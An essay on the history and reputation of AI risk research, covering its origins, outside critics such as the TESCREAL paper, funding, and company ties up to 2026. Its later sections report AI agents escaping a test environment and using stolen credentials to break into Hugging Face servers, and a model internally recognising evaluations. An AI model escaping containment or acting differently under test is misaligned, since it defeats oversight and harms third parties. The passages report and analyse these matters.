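Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 and joined Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI risk research. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how other young fields had grown, and chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016. Cryonics and Drexler's molecular nanotechnology had both grown very slowly, and after half a century cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people.

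Muehlhauser found that cryonics and nanotechnology had three things in common. Their advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, which annoyed scientists who felt their own research deserved the attention. The advocates also dismissed the neighbouring science, cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other, although it was the obvious source of recruits and research money. The scientists then shut them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed a professional society's bylaws to exclude cryonicists, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Muehlhauser warns that this historian may be biased.

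He also wrote that the fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful, and that he was "very uncertain" whether the other factors mattered. He had read quickly, and some of his information on nanotechnology came from conversations with its early advocates. Another of his cases, American bioethics, gives a further reason for doubt, because it grew despite annoying many doctors in the neighbouring profession. Theologians and philosophers had taken over questions that doctors had neglected, and they had foundation money and a subject that nobody else was teaching. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

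AI risk researchers had ignored the first warning for years. According to its own newsletter, the institute spent 12 years building a movement before it turned to research. The Summits got far more attention than its papers. After 2013 the institute published more mathematics and sought less publicity, but Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks soon made the subject more famous than ever.

Many people around the institute thought themselves more rational than the experts, and they continued to think so after it was renamed MIRI. Its March 2013 newsletter used Yudkowsky's claim that 85 per cent of doctors "can't solve simple Bayesian word problems" to advertise a medical company run by Michael Vassar, the institute's former president. Russell and the organisers in Puerto Rico were more tactful with AI researchers and asked for their help.

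The third step, organised exclusion, mostly didn't happen. AI researchers joked and lost interest, and Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI's 2008 panel, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But no AI society changed its bylaws to keep out Yudkowsky's followers. Norvig had spoken at a Singularity Summit, and a standard textbook cited Yudkowsky. The field possibly avoided exclusion because the institute never competed with AI laboratories for money, whereas Drexler's supporters wanted a share of a large federal programme. Muehlhauser had tried to correct the institute's faults before he wrote about the same faults in other fields, which may have inclined him to think they mattered. His own field took the first two steps but wasn't excluded as cryonics was.

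### What changed researchers' minds

Names probably mattered least. The story of the AI researcher who stopped reading at the word "Singularity" shows that a bad name can lose an organisation a reader, but there is no comparable story of anybody taking up AI safety because MIRI sounded respectable. The terms "alignment" and "AI safety" were more useful, because academics could use them in grant applications and course titles without explaining the singularity.

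Scientists' credentials got AI risk a hearing. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander valued Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists took AI safety seriously, and thought it showed this better than a philosopher's book could. Quanta Magazine (2020) described Russell as "a ubiquitous figure" at international meetings on AI risk. But some machine-learning researchers saw him as a representative of old-fashioned AI, and people who listened did not necessarily agree. No field had formed around earlier warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good, who were at least as eminent.

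The 2015 grants and the 2016 research problems gave researchers work to do. Grants can attract people who do not share the funder's worries, so the size of the field is poor evidence of how many researchers feared a catastrophe. The reformulated problems had a more lasting effect than the grants because they fitted the way machine-learning researchers already worked.

Meanwhile, AI was improving fast. In 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising images. They learned to play most Atari games at a human level, and in 2016 one beat a Go champion. The computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then more than once a year. Burden credits both this progress and *Superintelligence* with attracting talent and money after 2014, but the two came too close together for anyone to measure their effects separately.

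The order of events nevertheless suggests that progress in AI mattered most. The basic argument had existed since 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed it by the early 2000s, but most AI researchers remained unmoved until AI systems began to work well. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, also attributed his colleagues' change of mind to this progress. Progress also made the new research possible. By 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could answer questions, write essays and do simple sums, and researchers could test whether a model that many of them used would do what people meant.

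## How outsiders have judged AI risk research since 2022

By 2022 researchers on AI risk had university posts, experiments to run and a new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He supported effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The movement started with global poverty, but by 2022 many of its members were longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority. They considered AI one of the greatest threats to that future.

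### FTX and an email from 1996

FTX's grant-making body, the Future Fund, funded research, media projects and organisations that spread longtermist ideas. Some of its grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who had begun studying the AI safety community that year. Ahmed said the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

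Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had moved into an Oxford office building shared with effective altruist charities. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes a "delirious summer" when every other person there seemed to be travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his donations. FTX collapsed in late 2022, and it emerged that he had swindled millions of people. The fraud embarrassed a movement that prided itself on careful judgement, and outsiders could fairly hold that against the movement, though the fraud had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

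The community kept growing after the collapse. When Ahmed and her co-authors began their study, they asked one another why it would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. By 2024, Ahmed thought it was bigger than ever.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, and published its text. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in longtermist circles before turning against them, had found the email, and Bostrom knew it was about to become public. In it he had written that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while explaining how most people would take that remark. In his apology he called the email "disgusting" and said he had first apologised within a day of sending it. But he added that whether genes contribute to differences in ability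 between groups was not his area of expertise, and some of his staff disapproved of the apology.

Oxford suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. The email still did a kind of damage that FTX had not, because it came from the circle in which the field began. Bostrom had long since distanced himself from the Extropians, but their old messages could still embarrass him 25 years later.

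### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. On its website, the institute blames "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. It says that the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

The Oxford Times quoted a university spokesperson who said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and, after doing so, had decided to close the institute. The spokesperson also praised the institute's contribution to an "emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately said it was closing the institute because it lacked the administrative capacity to manage it. He said he had asked whether the email played any part and was told it had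 not. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

The student newspaper Cherwell recounted both scandals in its report of the closure, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause, because the hiring freeze began two years before FTX collapsed. Ough's interviews suggest an older quarrel with the philosophers, who wanted papers in prestigious journals, while the institute, according to its former assistant director Niel Bowerman, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Its staff once counted 308 emails in the effort to get one small grant into their account, and they adopted "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work.

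The institute was also difficult to work with. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. The institute also asked its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and this was badly received. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlasted it. The scandals may have lost Bostrom's institute friends when it was looking for another home in Oxford, but nobody has shown that they caused its closure.

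The closure shows a drawback of relying on a university's reputation. Staff valued Oxford's name so much that they hesitated to leave, even when the faculty would not let them hire. Research on the subject survived easily. The institute's work on AI policy had already become a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and former staff work in AI companies, government agencies and other parts of Oxford.

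### The TESCREAL argument

That spring Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. It was the most ambitious attempt to judge the field by its history. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is nearly the same as Extropianism, and "rationalism" here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people think more clearly.

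DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, says that the paper sets out to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The argument of Gebru and Torres has four steps:

1. The beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.
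2. As a result, racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists are still widespread among people who want to build AGI.
3. The systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.
4. Researchers should give up AGI and build systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

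Much of the recent history is sound. The Singularity Institute grew out of Extropian and Foresight circles, and Bostrom and Sandberg were Extropians before they worked at Oxford. Torres told Hendrix that large companies such as Google invested in AGI for profit, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the idea from these movements. Torres also said that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI now without these movements. That is much harder to believe, because Turing and Good discussed machines that surpass humans decades before the Extropians existed.

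The argument is weakest at the words "as a result". Showing that eugenicist attitudes are widespread in a movement today requires evidence about its present members, not just a history of their ideas. Bostrom's email is evidence about one founder in 1996. The best-known cases of racial bias in AI also fit the argument badly. They include face-analysis programs that made more errors with some groups than others, and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for treatment. These systems had the kind of defined tasks that Gebru and Torres recommend, and building them did not require a belief in superintelligence.

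Critics of this kind of argument call it the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Whether a machine would resist being switched off does not depend on what its designers' teachers thought about heredity. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint when Horgan explained belief in the singularity as a wish to escape death. Torres and Gebru could fairly answer that they were explaining why people want to build AGI, and that motives matter when those people ask the public to trust them. Torres also thinks advanced technology is dangerous. In a passage that Brennan quotes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres calls a global catastrophe almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate.

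Brennan thinks the acronym helps show outsiders which assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe that voters should choose their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared premises as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

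Torres also accuses longtermists of being willing to sacrifice living people for a tiny chance of saving vast numbers in the future. Brennan replies that philosophers who discuss such trades usually regard them as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI mostly do so because they expect it within decades. If so, the main disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and when, and the history of transhumanism cannot settle it. Both Brennan's essay and Ough's history appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, so neither is a wholly independent defence.

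### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Gebru and many of the field's other critics belong to AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. In the same special issue as the TESCREAL paper, Ahmed and her colleagues examined how the AI safety community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had become a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. A student could find the ideas, the training and a job in the same network. Ahmed often met people wearing effective altruist clothing who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

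This kind of study can show how a community recruits and persuades, but not how many AI safety researchers share the community's beliefs. The special issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that other outlets found hard to accept, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. The editors were proud of this because earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community. It was still a weaker check than review by strangers, and critics of AI safety make the same complaint about Less Wrong.

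Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and defined pure ethics in the same way. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a group.

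They also asked how easily a chain of co-authors could connect a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. They shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers, without changing the network, to find out what chance alone would produce.

| | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety-ethics chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
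| Safety-ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The shuffled network depends on them almost as much, though, mostly because a few prolific authors hold any such network together. The last row is better evidence of a divide, but the 83.1 per cent figure overstates the separation, because 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists.

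AI safety and AI ethics researchers both have a reason to keep their distance from each other. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers find ethics research hard to use because they can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They found that those with a technical focus collaborated less across disciplines and valued research with human subjects less. Most participants came through a conference that deliberately brings safety and ethics together, so the gap in the wider field may well be larger.

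Research on AI safety has grown faster than research on AI ethics. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking the share about ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

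*Whose Safety?* cites Gebru and Torres and concludes that safety research neglects racism because of its intellectual roots. The method cannot show this, because each paper had to go into a single category, and discrimination was defined as part of ethics, while safety covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial bias therefore counted as ethics by definition. The growth figures do not have this problem, and they explain some of the resentment, since ethics researchers are watching a field whose priorities they reject become larger than their own.

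### The extinction statement and the charge of distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, signed it, as did the heads of leading AI companies.

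Nobody could sign the statement without taking extinction seriously, unlike the mild open letter of 2015. Bengio's signature meant more than Bostrom's would have, because he had been sceptical of part of the argument in *Superintelligence* and owed nothing to the Extropians. But the statement included no estimate of how likely extinction was, and the company heads who signed it had an obvious interest in making their products sound powerful.

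Some press coverage still linked catastrophic AI risk to fringe thinking and religion. Huw Price quotes two examples in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). *Nature*, which had mocked cold fusion in 1990, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* described the danger as "purely hypothetical" and traced it to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". It quoted critics who said the claims sounded more like religion than research, as Horgan had said of the singularity in 2008.

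*Nature*'s complaint was partly a psychological prediction, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into four groups. One group read five news items about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in subject. All four groups then rated the various risks.

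News about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. But that result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

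Respondents in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two as about equal if they happened. The equal ratings are odd because an existential harm could end humanity. Some respondents probably did not take the existential scenario literally.

The experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias. They don't show whether it affects grants, researchers' careers or legislators' time, which is what ethics researchers mostly mean by distraction. Money a foundation spends on extinction risk can't also fund work on bias, even if people worry about both.

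### Publishing outside the journals

AI safety researchers publish much of their work on their own websites, on Less Wrong and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years do not want to wait. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has reported more ordinary excuses from researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy.

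Scholars in other fields may not see much of the research on AI risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a point of no return. Several papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one contained the prediction that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Russell and Bostrom had argued that a machine needs no feelings to be dangerous, so these papers are poor examples of the field's reasoning. The review covered only articles in two academic databases, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. An outsider who searches the academic literature in the usual way can therefore end up judging the field by some of its weaker work.

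Another problem is duplicated effort. Researchers on language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore their conferences and then "rediscover" methods they already use. The most serious problem is a shortage of outside critics. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. A small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers on scheming. They already expect powerful AI soon, so they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as people once did with apes that used signs.

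*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, which Goodstein found that some speakers at the cold fusion conference on Maui did not do.

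The field's reliance on one dominant donor makes independent criticism harder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on advanced AI, and its grants support many of the organisations that train new researchers. It is also the main funder of Transformer. Transformer still published such a critical article, which is a good sign, but other critics may not be as bold.

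The view that the field is cut off from science is nevertheless out of date. All 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count come from leading conferences, where strangers review submissions. Reviewing there is poor enough that one large conference has had to condemn reviewers who let ChatGPT do the work. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds also now post papers online before review. Cold fusion researchers published among themselves because journals turned them away. AI safety researchers can mostly choose whether to do so, which means they have less excuse for their isolation and could end it more easily.

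### Who still minds the origins

Research on catastrophic AI risk has mostly lost its stigma among computer scientists. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought work on existential risk was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their wariness to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The remaining distrust seems to be directed more at Less Wrong than at the subject. Krueger has warned the site's users that some established researchers think they are very confident but know little.

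It is harder to say how many AI researchers expect a disaster. People often quote a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent if AI reached human level. The figure helped to make the worry respectable because it came from researchers who built AI. But Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2018 paper, published well before ChatGPT, and the Future of Humanity Institute lists that paper among its key publications. The survey by Bo and colleagues is much newer but is about research methods. Student numbers and the names on the 2023 statement are better evidence of a change in attitude, though they do not show what a typical researcher believes.

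Americans do not seem to be put off by the origins of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2026 Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and found this pattern in all five. It also reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. SETI's supporters never won similar acceptance in Congress, where opponents could defeat them by joking about Martians.

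People can be somewhat concerned without acting, however. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to imagine themselves in the scenarios described. These obstacles are unrelated to transhumanism, and a field with no controversial past would face them too. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

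The field's origins do most harm to its reputation among AI ethics researchers and the social scientists who work with them. Many of these critics use the TESCREAL paper as a standard reference, which lets them attribute the field's priorities to its origins. This is a loss for safety researchers, because ethics researchers know a good deal about how institutions misuse AI and how to study the people it affects. Renaming the field would not help, because these critics have read its history. Evidence that safety researchers care about present harms might help, as might joint work by researchers who already publish on both safety and ethics.

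In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who are serious critics of AI risk research, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand the damage AI may do, the most neglected defence.

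This is the old dispute over Good's intelligence explosion, but with much better data. Rapid self-improvement will look more likely if AI starts to do open-ended research as well as it now proves theorems. However respectable its supporters have become, the case for a sudden takeover will look weaker if AI remains worse at research than at proofs.

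## What acceptance by companies and governments has cost

By 2026 AI companies were among the main employers of people who study catastrophic AI risk, and governments were among the main funders. Researchers had gained money and access to the systems they wanted to study, but they now depended on institutions they might need to criticise.

### How the field helped to start the companies

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, the main early funders of work on AI risk, were also early investors in DeepMind, which began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Elon Musk, who had paid for the 2015 research grants, helped found OpenAI that December. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, more than two-thirds of what the funder spent on technical AI safety that year.

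Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has the closest ties to the field. Dario Amodei, who had co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, co-founded it in 2021 with Chris Olah and other former colleagues. Amodei and Olah had both co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Early investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Sam Bankman-Fried later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

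People who feared advanced AI had a reason to build it, because if somebody was going to do so anyway, they wanted it to be somebody careful. Drexler had argued similarly for developing assemblers before less trustworthy countries did. But a careful company can still speed up a race by joining it. Tallinn has said it is fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he fears, though he denies that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money.

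### Who pays for the research

Published grants for AI safety between 2005 and mid-2026 add up to about $764 million. The largest sources were:

| Source | Published grants |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $177 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce it grew out of | $159 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly Tallinn's money | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British government research agency | $74 million |
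| Future of Life Institute | $39 million |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million |

Governments began giving more than philanthropists around 2023, when Britain and then several other countries set up institutes to study advanced AI. Over the whole period governments gave about $339 million, or 44 per cent of the total, so philanthropists have still given more overall. The comparison is rough because much of the British figure is the £100 million budget of a taskforce, and Open Philanthropy's own yearly totals add up to about $305 million, well above the sum of its published grants. But the field no longer relies on a few rich donors as it did in 2012.

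These figures exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams, which is probably their main contribution. Companies account for little of the donated money, and an industry fund for safety research has given only $9.2 million. Venture investors, who expect a return, have put another $268 million into start-ups that sell AI security or tools for understanding models.

Employment is harder to measure, but a rough guide is who produced the field's notable papers, policies and new organisations. Companies accounted for 26 per cent of these between 2024 and mid-2026, governments for 24 per cent and independent researchers for 29 per cent. Anthropic appeared more often than any other organisation. People also move between sectors. Jasmine Wang, for example, worked at OpenAI, led a team at the British institute and then returned to OpenAI.

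Researchers who stay outside the companies still need the companies' models. They can test a chatbot through its public website, but they usually need the developer's permission to see a model before release or examine its internal workings.

### Fewer people study the distant problems

A company that pays for safety research will naturally want help with the models it has or expects to have soon. Such work has grown enormously, while the older, more philosophical research has shrunk. Strategy and abstract theory made up 67 per cent of the field's recorded activity from 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent from 2024 to 2026. The first figure is imprecise because it represents only six of nine events, but other evidence also suggests a decline. In 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and MIRI gave up most of its technical research to work on communications and policy.

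AI companies' own long-term projects have not always lasted. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, shows how company interest can help a subject grow. It has received only about $1 million in published grants, but annual papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Companies have models to examine and can pay the researchers themselves.

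The companies caused only part of the narrowing. Abstract theory lost support around 2020, when it became clear that the most capable AI would come from large neural networks, which the theory did little to explain. The newer research has also produced evidence on some of the original worries. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had feared a model that would behave well only when it detected a test. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found signs that it classed the exchange as a test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark conversations, but in less than 1 per cent of real ones. This finding shows that test results alone may mislead, though not that Opus 4.6 behaved worse in ordinary use. Nobody could have made it without access to the model's internals.

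Acceptance has hurt research on problems that will appear only in AI systems far more capable than today's. Universities and foundations could fund this research, but the people best qualified to do it can earn much more by studying current models at a company.

### Safety research and safety claims as sales aids

Critics use the word "safetywashing" when a company presents ordinary product development as safety work, or uses a reputation for safety to sell AI. The best example of safety research that improved products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Paul Christiano, Leike and others developed in 2017. It works in three steps:

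1. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The system practises giving answers that the second model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). It also made language models much more pleasant to use. Companies now train nearly all commercial chatbots with RLHF or similar methods, and the number of papers on these methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped to create a product that attracted huge investment in more powerful AI.

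Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people like, which is not the same as making a system honest, and it may have brought forward the day when more dangerous systems exist. Its defenders can fairly reply that alignment research was meant to get machines to do what people want, so it would be strange to complain when it works, and that few people would have used a safety method that made AI useless. Neither point shows that RLHF reduced the overall risk of a catastrophe.

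Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a machine could destroy humanity makes it sound capable enough for office work. Others suspect companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will shut out smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

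Alexander has the stronger argument about sincerity, but a sincere warning can still help a company recruit staff and impress investors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of a research group critical of the industry, makes a related complaint in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while concentrating on possible future catastrophes and neglecting its chatbot's ordinary errors and misuse.

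### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

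About a month later OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

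The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the rules as these stood at the time, and they denied being the source of a press report that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. Each described a different incident:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
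- Jasmine Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she later asked the IT department to end this access, and it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior people supported the work.

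Both accounts could be partly true. All three researchers describe situations that involved confidential information, so OpenAI may well have had some rule in mind. The researchers could also be right that it was enforcing rules that had been unclear, or had not existed, a month earlier. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished carelessness or used it as an excuse.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee who sees a colleague lose his job after dealing with an outside auditor will probably be more careful about what to tell the next auditor. Korbak and colleagues feared this, and also that OpenAI would use the dismissals to restrict METR's access. They still praised the company for working with outside auditors that summer. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. OpenAI's staff had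 also spoken out, with 394 of them signing a petition about the pace of AI development.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made conditional promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

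On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was often impossible to say whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

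The company also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's judgment that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive gave a more commercial reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

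Dangerous abilities are hard to measure, which is a real problem for any policy based on thresholds. The other reasons are less convincing grounds for dropping the promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when safeguards are out of reach and rivals are pressing ahead. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be beyond one company, and hoped that governments would help by the time they were needed. Still, a pause by one careful developer might do little good if less careful ones overtook it.

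Anthropic replaced the promise with a policy that separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It committed to publishing safety goals and grading its own progress towards them, reporting on risks every three to six months, and having outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Outsiders therefore get more information but have fewer commitments they can enforce. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

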